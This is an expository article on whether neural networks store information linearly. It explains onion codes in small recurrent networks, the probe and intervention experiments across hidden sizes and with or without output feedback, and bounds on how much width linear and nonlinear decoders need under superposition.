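# When neural networks store information nonlinearly, and whether large transformers do

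## Linear codes, onion codes and how each is read

Each stage of a neural network's computation takes in a list of numbers, called an internal vector, and produces another. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each property of the input is represented by its own direction, and that each vector is the sum of the directions for the properties present. Many methods for explaining what language models compute, and for steering them, assume something like this.

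In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) reported an exception. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store it all in a single vector, to repeat random sequences of symbols. The smallest networks stored all the symbols along the same directions and marked their order by size. They called this an onion representation, because a reader has to remove the outer layer to get at the next one. Their networks were tiny, and whether transformers, the much larger networks behind current language models, store anything in the same way is a separate question. It is hard to answer partly because the word "linear" covers at least two different claims.

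### Internal vectors and the tools for reading them

The number of coordinates in an internal vector is its width, or hidden size. A feature is a property of the input that the vector carries: that the text is a question, say, or that the third token is b. (A token is one unit of input. In a language model it is a word or part of a word; in the experiments on repeating sequences it is a bare symbol.)

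A transformer's central vector is the residual stream. Each token has one, and every layer reads it and adds its output to it. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) describes this as adding new information linearly, while later layers refine what is already there. Addition alone does not make the content linear, because each layer's output is a nonlinear function of what it read. Most transformers also apply layer normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common variant, rescales without first subtracting the mean of the coordinates. Rescaling seems poorly suited to information stored in size, though much depends on which size is meant.

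Researchers mainly use probes and interventions to find out what a vector holds. A probe is a small model trained to read a feature from the vector. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. A probe can show that the vector contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by editing the vector and checking whether the network's output changes as predicted.

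A failed linear probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the information may be stored linearly in terms of a different feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence of nonlinear storage. When researchers probed the same vectors for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99 per cent accuracy in one of the middle layers.

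The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which every feature that a network uses has a linear code, and a weak form, in which some features do. Lee and colleagues observe that the weak form is hard to refute because it is compatible with almost any result, whereas one clear counterexample would refute the strong form. Csordás and colleagues challenged only the strong form, and they accept that linear codes are common. Lee and colleagues count five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, so its meaning has had many chances to drift.

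### Built as a sum, read as a weighted sum

Most researchers now know the hypothesis in the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They define a linear representation as one in which each feature has a fixed direction, and an internal vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. One advantage they list is that this format makes features "linearly accessible", meaning that a neuron in the next layer can select a feature in a single step.

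That advantage does not follow from the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define the two properties separately in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, noting that researchers have often treated them as equivalent. Here f is the internal vector that a given text produces, and z₁, z₂, … are the values of the features in that text.

- **Linear representation** means that there are fixed representation vectors aᵢ, one for each feature, such that f = Σ zᵢaᵢ for every text.
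- **Linear accessibility** means that there are fixed probe vectors bᵢ, one for each feature, such that zᵢ ≈ ⟨bᵢ, f⟩ for every text, with an error below some chosen tolerance.

The brackets stand for a weighted sum, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Linear representation restricts how the network builds the vector, while linear accessibility restricts how anyone may read it.

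If f = Σ zⱼaⱼ, then probe i returns Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. To recover zᵢ, the probe must give about 1 on its own feature's vector and about 0 on all the others. Any response to the other vectors is interference, in which the presence of one feature distorts the reading of another. The definition of a linear representation doesn't guarantee that such a probe exists, so features can be represented linearly without a linear probe being able to read them accurately.

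Garg and colleagues illustrate the good case with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for happy. These vectors are only 45 degrees apart, but the probe vector (1, −1) gives 1 on cat and 0 on happy, and (0, 1) gives 0 on cat and 1 on happy. A text about a happy cat produces (2, 1), and both probes return exactly 1. Each probe vector must be perpendicular to the *other* feature's representation vector, but the representation vectors need not be perpendicular to each other.

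If happy's vector is instead (0.4, 0), it points the same way as cat's but is shorter. A linear probe's response to happy is then exactly 0.4 times its response to cat, whatever its weights, so it cannot give 1 for one and 0 for the other. You can still tell from the combined vector which features are present, because its first coordinate is 0 for neither, 0.4 for happy alone, 1 for cat alone and 1.4 for both. The code is still a sum of fixed vectors, but no single weighted sum picks out "happy". This happens because the two vectors are exactly parallel, whereas Garg and colleagues construct codes in which all the representation vectors point *almost* the same way and linear probes still work.

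The same distinction matters for superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has coordinates by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which stays small as long as few features are present at once. Garg and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, keeping every feature linearly accessible takes more coordinates than keeping it recoverable by some nonlinear method.

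Yao, Li and Liu (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that representation vectors and probe vectors are different kinds of object even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we double the scale of the first coordinate in the cat example, Happy's original vector changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), but the probe for cat must change from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1) to keep its readings correct. So finding a probe vector is not the same as finding the vector that the network adds.

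### The toy onion model

To show the onion code without the complications of a trained network, Csordás and colleagues constructed a toy model in which the code is built in. It has a vector memory, which starts at zero, and a single number for the current scale, which starts at 1. Each arriving token has a fixed vector. The model multiplies that vector by the current scale, adds the result to the memory, and then multiplies the scale by a constant γ, which the authors set to 0.4. After three tokens with vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃ the memory holds

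h = x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃.

This is a magnitude-coded store. The direction of a component gives the identity of the token, and its size gives the position.

At each step of the repeat phase, the model outputs the token whose direction is strongest in the memory, and that token becomes the next input. The scale has restarted at −1 and shrinks as before through −γ and −γ², so adding the returned token at the current scale subtracts it at the same strength at which it was stored. The next token is then the strongest. Repeatedly outputting the strongest token and subtracting it is called peeling. The toy model learns only its token vectors and output layer. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy on the validation sequences.

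Peeling works only if the earliest remaining token outweighs all the later ones together, which is why γ has to be small. If a token is stored at scale 1, the tokens after it have scales γ, γ², γ³ and so on. In the worst case they are all the same token, so their contributions add up along one direction. The total can then approach γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which stays below 1 when γ is below 0.5. At γ = 0.4, the later tokens never add up to more than two thirds of the one in front of them. At γ = 0.6, peeling fails on a sequence as short as b, a, a, a, because the three a's contribute 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176 against 1 for the b, and the model would output a first. But a small γ also makes the scales shrink fast. At γ = 0.4, the ninth token is stored at 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, and the computer needs enough numerical precision to preserve it.

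### A sequence of three tokens, peeled

Suppose there are only two tokens, a with vector (1, 0) and b with vector (0, 1). (Letters without a subscript are tokens here and have nothing to do with the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ above.) The sequence a, b, a becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4).

Peeling it takes three steps.

| Step | Memory | Strongest token, named as output | Subtract | What remains |
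|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.16, 0.4) | a | 1 × (1, 0) | (0.16, 0.4) |
| 2 | (0.16, 0.4) | b | 0.4 × (0, 1) | (0.16, 0) |
| 3 | (0.16, 0) | a | 0.16 × (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The value 1.16 initially combines the first and third tokens. The last a becomes readable only after the other two tokens have been removed.

Could a linear probe read the third token directly, without peeling? Three positions and two tokens give only eight possible sequences, so we can list them all in order of their first coordinate.

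| Sequence | Stored vector | a in first place? | a in second place? | a in third place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, b, b | (0, 1.56) | no | no | no |
| b, b, a | (0.16, 1.4) | no | no | yes |
| b, a, b | (0.4, 1.16) | no | yes | no |
| b, a, a | (0.56, 1) | no | yes | yes |
| a, b, b | (1, 0.56) | yes | no | no |
| a, b, a | (1.16, 0.4) | yes | no | yes |
| a, a, b | (1.4, 0.16) | yes | yes | no |
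| a, a, a | (1.56, 0) | yes | yes | yes |

The two coordinates always sum to 1.56, because each position contributes its scale to one or the other. All eight points therefore lie on a straight line, and the second coordinate adds no information to the first. Whatever its weights, a linear classifier can only cut that line at a single point and label one side yes and the other no.

A single cut anywhere between 0.56 and 1 on the first coordinate is enough to read the first position. Subtracting 0.28 from that coordinate also gives a rough numerical reading, within 0.28 of 1 when the sequence starts with a and within 0.28 of 0 when it starts with b. For the third position, the answers alternate down the table. The sequences with a in third place have first coordinates 0.16, 0.56, 1.16 and 1.56, and those without have 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.4. No single cut separates the two groups, and the best one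 gets five of the eight right, where guessing would get four. For the second position, the best cut gets six right.

The code works much like written numbers. The first token is like the leading digit, which one can judge from the number's rough size. The last token is like the units digit, and someone who knows only that a number is near 700 can't tell whether it is odd. A nonlinear probe that could make seven cuts in the line would sort the eight sequences correctly, but each further token roughly doubles the number of cuts, and a nine-token sequence would need 511. Peeling avoids this growth by reading one token at a time.

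Elhage and colleagues had sketched a related code in an appendix two years before the onion result. Their example packs two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into the single number t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, where Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, t is 0.72, with x in the first decimal place and y in the second. They doubted that networks use such schemes widely. Most of a network's computation is linear, so it would have to unpack the numbers before using them, and the abrupt steps involved are probably hard to learn. The onion code seems to partly avoid this learning problem, since a network that receives its own output as input needs only to pick the strongest token and subtract it.

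In the worked example, the relative magnitudes of a vector's components identify the sequence. The sequences a, b, a and b, a, b differ at every position, but their vectors, (1.16, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.16), have the same overall norm, or length, of about 1.23, so the norm cannot tell them apart. Multiplying a whole vector by ten would not change the relative magnitudes, so a normalization step that rescales all components together need not erase an onion code.

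Trained networks can differ from this simple description. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a recurrent network that repeats English words sound by sound. They found that a sound's contribution to the vector shrinks with position, as in an onion code, but also rotates.

### Whether the onion code counts as linear

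If the features are statements such as "a is in first place" and "b is in third place", six in all for three-token sequences, the toy code exactly meets the definition of a linear representation. The vector for "a in first place" is (1, 0), for "a in second place" (0.4, 0) and for "a in third place" (0.16, 0), with the same pattern for b along the other axis. Every stored vector is the sum of the three that apply. Linear accessibility fails for the second and third positions. Changing b to a in first place moves any weighted sum of the coordinates 6.25 times as far as the same change in third place, so the early tokens outweigh the late ones whatever the weights.

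Csordás and colleagues place the onion code outside the linear representation hypothesis. They take a linear code to give each position its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for it, so that anyone who knows the subspace can read or replace that position's token independently of the rest. An onion code has no such subspaces. A token has the same direction at every position, any direction carries information from several layers at once, and a reader can extract only the strongest token at a given moment. Lee and colleagues agree and list the result among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis.

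Under the additive definition, however, the toy code is linear and only its readout is nonlinear. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), requires that features in a linear representation combine by addition and that scaling represent a feature's intensity. He mentions near-linear readability only as a possible third condition, and is not confident that it belongs in the definition. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) likewise states the hypothesis in terms of weighted sums, with no condition on reading. Csordás and colleagues' own formulas fit this description, with a nonlinear map from the hidden vector to the tokens and a map back that is, in their words, "a simple weighted sum".

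The two sides agree on every number in the table and disagree only about what the word should cover. The condition about intensity somewhat weakens the additive reading. If "a in third place" could be present at two and a half times its normal strength, its vector would be 2.5 × (0.16, 0) = (0.4, 0), which is the vector for "a in second place". The toy code stays unambiguous only because a token is either in a position or not. For features that come in degrees, such as how positive a review is, a code that uses a vector's size to represent position can't also use it to represent intensity.

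The choice of definition matters in practice because researchers usually test for linear codes either by reading a feature with a linear probe or by adding a vector to change what the model does. On an onion code, adding a vector works but a linear probe makes errors. For example, adding 0.4 × (1, −1) to the stored vector for a, b, a changes it from (1.16, 0.4) to (1.56, 0), which is the table's entry for a, a, a. This edit requires knowing that the second token was b, whereas with separate subspaces the token could be overwritten without knowing what it was. A linear probe for the second token gets two of the eight sequences wrong. A model that can be steered by adding vectors may therefore still use an onion code.

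## How hidden size and output feedback change what a recurrent network learns

The toy model's designers built an onion code into it. The trained networks in the same study learned how to store a sequence, and they did not all learn the same method. Csordás and colleagues varied the networks' width and, in a second set of networks, stopped feeding each output back as the next input. The width results suggest that small networks put all their tokens on the same directions because they lack room. The feedback results, reported in the paper's appendices, show that this explanation is incomplete.

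### The repeat task and the update gate

The networks had to repeat random sequences of one to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. After reading a sequence, a network received a special token that marked the start of the repeat phase, and then had to output the sequence in its original order. As in the toy model, each token it output became its next input.

There are about 20 trillion possible nine-token sequences, and the training set had one million sequences of all lengths, so a network could not succeed by memorization. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six widths, from 48 to 1024. On 5,000 new sequences, the networks of width 48 repeated 95 per cent without a mistake, those of width 64 repeated 97 per cent, and the wider ones made almost no errors.

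All of these networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs. At each step a GRU mixes its old vector with new content, which it computes from the incoming token and the old vector:

new vector = (1 − z) × old vector + z × new content.

Here z is the update gate, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each coordinate, which the network recomputes at every step. New content replaces a coordinate's old value when its gate number is near 1, and the old value stays when that number is near 0. The researchers preferred GRUs to LSTM (long short-term memory) networks because a GRU has only one vector to edit, whereas an LSTM carries two from step to step.

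Such a gate could produce an onion code. Suppose the new content depends only on the incoming token. Each token then enters the vector at strength z, and each later step multiplies that strength by its own value of 1 − z. If z stays at 0.5, three tokens end up with strengths of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The last token is the largest, so peeling would return the sequence backwards. To make the first token the largest, z must fall as the sequence goes on. Values of 1, 0.29 and 0.10 leave the three tokens at about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, close to the toy model's proportions of 1 to 0.4 to 0.16.

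The same gate can also store the tokens separately. A coordinate whose gate is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards holds only the first token. If the gate is 1 for two steps and then 0, the second token overwrites the first and stays. A network with enough coordinates could reserve a group of them for each position by closing each group's gates at a different step.

### Three hypotheses about the stored sequence

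Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position had its own subspace. To test this, they swapped parts of the stored vector between two sequences. Suppose the network has read e, d, f, c in one run and b, g, a, h in another. If positions have separate subspaces, copying the first and third subspaces from the second run into the first run should make the network output b, d, a, c.

The subspaces don't have to align with individual coordinates, so the researchers kept the network fixed and trained a rotation of the vector together with an assignment of each rotated coordinate to at most one position. The number of coordinates per position was also learned, because a network might use more coordinates for the first token, which every sequence has, than for the ninth. They counted an edit as successful only if the whole output sequence was correct.

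These swaps nearly always worked at width 1024 and never at widths 48 and 64. Only 18 per cent worked at width 256, even though networks of that width repeat sequences almost perfectly.

The second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. The sequence b, d, a, c would become the pairs (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). Pairs are useful to a network that receives its own output, because after outputting d it can find the pair that begins with d and output the other member, a. Pairs alone are not enough for a sequence such as b, d, b, a, in which two pairs begin with b, so Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks must also use some other mechanism. Swapping pairs succeeded 97 per cent of the time at width 256 and about half the time at 128, but failed at the two smallest widths.

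To test the third hypothesis, the researchers looked at the update gates. In a network of width 1024, the gates closed sharply, freezing one group of coordinates after another in the same pattern for every input sequence. In a network of width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, as the arithmetic above requires for an onion code.

The gate patterns are only suggestive, since the paper shows them for just two of the networks. The stronger evidence is an edit designed for an onion code. To replace the token at position j, the researchers subtracted a vector for the old token and added one for the new token, multiplying both by a scale that depended on j. They learned one vector per token and used it at every position. Each coordinate had its own scale,

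s = gγʲ + βj + b,

where the intervention learns the four numbers g, γ, β and b. The first term gives the exponential shrinkage of an onion code, and the second allows a steady drift with position.

The table gives the share of successful edits at each width, averaged over five networks.

| Networks with feedback | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly, no edit | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
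| Swap one subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap one subspace per token pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At widths 48 and 64 only the onion edit works. Its success there could in principle come from the flexibility of the learned token vectors and not from the scaling. Csordás and colleagues checked this by fixing γ and β, so that the edit could no longer learn how scale changes with position, and accuracy at width 64 fell from 0.87 to 0.21. (The paper gives the fixed values as γ = 1 and β = 1. The second would leave a fixed linear trend in the scale, so β = 0 may have been intended.)

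The rows are not quite comparable because the single-position test replaced about half of the tokens at once, while the other two replaced one token at a time, which is easier. This difference may explain part of the gap between 0.18 and 0.97 at width 256, but it is unlikely to explain the zeros at 48 and 64. The onion edit also works on the wide networks, because their gates close in order too, so a high score is not enough to show that a network uses an onion code. At the two smallest widths, the evidence for an onion code depends on all three results together, and the onion edit still fails 13 to 17 per cent of the time.

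### Removing the feedback

By itself, the table is consistent with capacity pressure, the explanation that small networks use an onion code because they don't have enough width to give each feature its own direction. Csordás and colleagues propose this explanation, noting that a separate direction for every token at every position would take about 300 directions, while an onion code takes 30.

They tested that view with a second set of networks that had the same architecture, widths and task, but received only a blank token at each step of the repeat phase. These networks therefore had to keep track of their progress without seeing what they had already output.

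| Networks without feedback | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly, no edit | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap one subspace per position | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap one subspace per token pair | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
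| Small nonlinear probe | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At width 64, the networks without feedback solved the task, and a linear probe decoded the stored sequence with an accuracy of 0.89. The same kind of probe scored 0.01 on networks of the same width with feedback. The networks with feedback therefore did not use a largely linear code, even though 64 coordinates are enough for one with these sequences.

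At width 128, swapping single-position subspaces worked essentially every time in networks without feedback, so 128 coordinates are enough for nine separate subspaces with 30 tokens in each. The same test scored 0.01 in networks with feedback, which had enough room for the separate code but learned something else.

These results also help to validate the subspace test. Without the feedback, the same search for a rotation found working subspaces at 128 and working pair subspaces at 64. This is evidence that the scores of zero were not just failures of the search, which seem more likely when the subspaces are small.

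At width 64, the networks with feedback learned the onion code, even though it was less accurate. They repeated 97 per cent of sequences correctly, against 100 per cent for those without feedback. A network that receives its own output could in principle learn to ignore it and store the sequence as the others do, but these networks did not, and the experiments do not explain why. Perhaps the onion code is easier to find by small adjustments to the weights, even when a better code exists.

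Csordás and colleagues conclude that a network without feedback cannot learn an onion code at any width. This is plausible, even though the returned token gives the network no information that wasn't already in its own vector. Choosing the token turns a vector of overlapping components into a single definite symbol, which the network can then subtract exactly. Without feedback, it would have to make the same all-or-nothing choice within its own update rule. Nothing rules this out in principle, but these networks did not learn to do it. When the researchers trained a new GRU without feedback to decode the onion vectors of width 64, it got only a quarter of them right.

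The networks of width 48 are harder to interpret. The five without feedback repeated 88 per cent of sequences correctly on average, with large differences among them, compared with 95 per cent for those with feedback. The linear probe scored 0.31 and the nonlinear one 0.53, and none of the three edits worked more than a quarter of the time. A new GRU decoder that did receive its own output recovered 92 per cent of the sequences from these vectors, so they held most of the information, but its format is unknown. Limited capacity probably does matter at this width, and feedback helps compensate for it.

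Even at width 64, the network without feedback does not separate positions as cleanly as the widest networks do. Swapping single positions worked only 37 per cent of the time, although a linear probe could read most of the sequences. A swap requires subspaces that don't overlap, and fitting nine of them into 64 coordinates leaves about seven coordinates each. The probe can work despite some overlap, because it computes a weighted sum for every symbol at each position and picks the symbol with the highest total. It is also a less strict test than linear accessibility as Garg and colleagues define it.

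Csordás and colleagues infer from the score of 0.95 for pair swaps that these networks store pairs. That would be a little odd, since they suggest that pairs help a network look up the token it has just received back as input, and these networks receive nothing back. Alternatively, each token may be stored partly in its neighbours' coordinates. A pair swap would also succeed then, because it copies the neighbourhood along with the token. Either way, a small hidden size can make a network store positions less separately without producing an onion code.

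In these experiments, the onion code appears only when a network is narrow and receives its own output. Widening a network from 64 to 1024 coordinates replaces the onion code with separate subspaces, and removing the feedback at width 64 mostly has the same effect. Both findings are relevant to transformers, because language models also generate text by taking each output token as their next input.

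### How far the result extends

Csordás and colleagues never varied the length of the sequences or the number of symbols, so they did not test capacity pressure directly. A wider network has more room, but it also has many more weights and may be easier to train. A more direct test would keep the width fixed and make the sequences longer. They also give no results for widths between 64 and 128, so it is unclear whether the onion code disappears gradually or all at once.

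The task also suits an onion code unusually well, because the network only ever needs the tokens in their original order. The researchers say that an onion code works for recalling a sequence forwards or backwards, but not as a general store that can be read in any order.

Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, studied a task with a different pattern of memory access, in which networks saw a series of images and judged whether the current one matched the image one, two or three steps back. GRUs and LSTMs of width 256 kept the images in different subspaces according to how long ago they had appeared. Feeding the output ("match" or "no match") back as input would not help a network subtract an image, so one would not expect an onion code here. But these networks were fairly wide and had to remember only a few images,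 so the result is little evidence about narrow ones.

Csordás and colleagues suspected that LSTMs would learn onion codes too, but did not train any. The closest test is Momeni and colleagues' study of the word-repeating network, an LSTM of width 128 in which each sound's contribution shrinks and rotates with position. They edited stored English words to turn them into non-words. The onion edit produced the intended sequence 63 per cent of the time, and a version that added rotation reached 72 per cent. Swapping single-position subspaces never worked, and swapping pairs worked 17 per cent of the time. Training produced the shrinkage, which was absent from networks of the same design with random weights. The code was in the cell state, one of the LSTM's two vectors, and edits to the other vector never worked.

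When both the original and the edited word were real words, the onion edit and the rotating version each worked more than 99 per cent of the time, and even single-position swaps worked 57 per cent of the time. Part of the failure on non-words may therefore come from the decoder having learned which sounds usually follow each other in English, rather than from how the word is stored.

This LSTM meets both conditions under which the GRUs learned an onion code. Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), who built it, report in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* that it receives each output as its next input. According to Momeni and colleagues, it was the smallest version that repeated all its training words perfectly. Its partly onion-like code agrees with the GRU results, but one network cannot separate the effects of hidden size and feedback, and there were no LSTMs of other widths or without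 feedback to compare it with.

In a larger study of GRUs, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They then replaced each network's stored vector with one computed from a formula that combines a vector for each letter with a vector for its position and adds up the results. The networks still produced the right output for more than 99 per cent of lists on average. But Momeni and colleagues point out that an onion code also fits this formula, with position vectors that differ only in length, so the good fit doesn't show whether the networks stored position in direction or in size.

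State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks, and Csordás and colleagues chose to study GRUs partly with them in mind. The closest evidence on these models comes from *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026). They trained very small networks, most with only two hidden coordinates, to output each input again after a fixed delay. Some were simplified state-space models, which apply the same linear map to the old vector at every step. None of the networks received its own output as input.

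These networks had hidden states far too small for their inputs, but they did not stack the inputs along one direction. In the state-space model, each input's contribution rotated and shrank as it aged, so inputs of different ages pointed in different but overlapping directions. This agrees with the GRU control, in which a small hidden state without output feedback did not produce an onion code. The support is weak, though, because the inputs were numbers of varying size, and a vector's length already had to represent that size, so it wasn't available to represent position.

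No one appears to have repeated the width comparison or the feedback control on LSTMs or state-space models. The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists the onion code only for GRUs and cites only the original study for it.

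## How much width and numerical precision each code needs

Csordás and colleagues base the capacity explanation on the number of directions each code needs. They count 300 for a code that separates every token at every position and 30 for an onion code. Their settings of 30 symbols and at most nine positions give 270 rather than 300, and the paper does not explain the difference. With 64 coordinates, 30 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but 270 or 300 cannot.

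How much this matters depends on how well a decoder can read features whose directions overlap. It also depends on numerical precision, because an onion code saves width by storing some tokens as very small numbers.

### Why counting directions is not enough

At most d vectors with d coordinates can all be perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Suppose we set each coordinate of each vector at random to either +1/√d or −1/√d, so that every vector has length 1. The overlap of two such vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random vectors, it is typically about 1/√d in size.

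Much larger overlaps quickly become rare as the width grows. Garg and colleagues use a calculation by which 1,024 coordinates have room for nearly nine million directions, with no two overlapping by more than 0.25. In 64 coordinates, a typical pair of random directions overlaps by 0.125, which puts them 83 degrees apart, so 270 directions are not obviously too many for the small GRUs.

The harder limit is interference among features that are active together, so the number of features active at once matters much more than the number that exist. A nine-token sequence activates nine of the 270 features, and a readout of any one of them also picks up its overlap with the other eight. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, and their total is typically √8 × 0.125, or about 0.35, against a signal of 1. If all eight have the same sign, the total is 8 × 0.125 = 1, as large as the signal.

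Wide angles do not guarantee that a decoder can separate every combination of features, either. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of three vectors of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They are as spread out as three vectors in a plane can be, but they add up to zero. An input with all three features active produces the same vector as an input with none, so no decoder can tell them apart.

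### Bounds for linear and nonlinear decoders

Garg and colleagues study how much width a code needs when its features interfere. The code has m features, at most k of which are active at once. A decoder must read every feature to within a tolerance ε, whichever features are active and whatever values between −1 and 1 they take.

If the decoder can be nonlinear, a width of k log(m/k), up to a constant factor, is enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct signals with few nonzero entries from few measurements. Among all the sets of feature values that would produce the observed vector, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Because it fits all the features jointly, it can attribute an overlap to the feature that caused it.

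A linear decoder uses the same probe for a feature whichever other features are active. Garg and colleagues prove that such a decoder needs a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m is enough. Ignoring logarithms, doubling the number of active features quadruples the width a linear decoder needs and doubles the width a nonlinear one needs.

To prove that k² log m is enough, they use the random vectors described above, with each feature's vector serving as its own probe.

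1. Each probe gives exactly 1 on its own feature, because every vector has length 1.
2. The overlap of any two vectors is an average of d random signs. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits the chance that it exceeds a value μ to 2exp(−dμ²/2).
3. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair at all exceeds μ is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). Once d is larger than 4 ln(m)/μ² this is less than 1, so at least one draw has no pair that overlaps by more than μ.
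4. With at most k features active, the total interference is below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps it below ε, and the width comes to 4k² ln(m)/ε².

The square appears because the proof covers the case where all k overlaps have the same sign. Each overlap must then be smaller than ε/k, and the overlap of random vectors shrinks only as the inverse square root of the width.

The proof that a linear decoder cannot work with a much smaller d is harder, because the probes may differ from the representation vectors. Garg and colleagues arrange the responses in an m-by-m table, where the entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Since the vectors have only d coordinates, at most d rows are independent, and the others are weighted sums of those rows. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries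 elsewhere must have many independent rows. So if d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must exceed ε/k in size.

A single entry of that size does no harm, because it takes about k of them together to push a reading off by ε. So Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and conclude that each group contains at least one interfering pair. If we draw the features as points and join every interfering pair with a line, every group of that size contains a line. Turán's theorem then implies that there are many lines in total, so some probe must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input that activates only k of the features with same-sign responses moves the probe by more than ε, although the probe's own feature is absent, so the code fails.

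The same width is necessary if each probe adds a constant to its total and passes the result through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But a ReLU can greatly reduce the average error. Shi and colleagues describe a code that stores two yes-or-no features on a single coordinate, adding 1 when the first is present and subtracting 1 when the second is. A ReLU on the coordinate reads the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative reads the second. The readings are wrong only when both features are present, because the 1 and the −1 cancel. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the other, this decoder accounts for 89 per cent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are.

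### What the bounds imply for the repeat task

For nine-token sequences, k is 9 and m is 270. If we set the unknown constants to one and use natural logarithms, a nonlinear decoder needs k log(m/k) ≈ 31 coordinates and a linear one needs k² log m ≈ 453. A width of 64 would then be enough for a nonlinear decoder but too small for a linear one, which would seem to fit the capacity explanation.

These figures are only illustrative. A network could store 270 features without overlap or interference in 270 coordinates, which is fewer than the 453 required here. With the constants from the proof and a tolerance of 0.5, the construction would need about 7,300 coordinates. These results describe how width grows when there are many more than 270 features.

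The lower bound does not apply at this size either. It holds only if ε exceeds √5 k^(3/2)/√m, which here is 3.7, and a tolerance that large is useless for features whose values lie between −1 and 1. With nine active features and a tolerance of 0.5, the bound applies only above about 14,600 features. Garg and colleagues also state a version for yes-or-no features that requires only k < √m, which is true here (9 < 16.4). But its proof again applies Alon's theorem to groups of m/(4k + 1) features, and the theorem requires more than k² features in each group, so the proof works only above about 3,000 features in total.

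The bounds also guarantee accuracy for every combination of nine features, including combinations that never occur, such as two tokens at the same position. Because these can be ignored, a linear code needs far fewer coordinates than the count of 270 suggests. Suppose that each of the nine positions has two coordinates of its own, 18 in total, and that the 30 tokens are evenly spaced around a circle, 12 degrees apart. The correct token then scores 1 on a linear probe and its neighbours on the circle score cos 12°, or 0.978, so picking the highest score always gives the right token.

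A linear code for this task therefore fits into 48 coordinates, and so also into 64. But the correct token's margin is only 0.022, which small errors in the stored vector would erase. Giving each position more coordinates isn't necessary, but it lets the tokens be placed further apart, which makes a linear code more robust and probably easier to learn.

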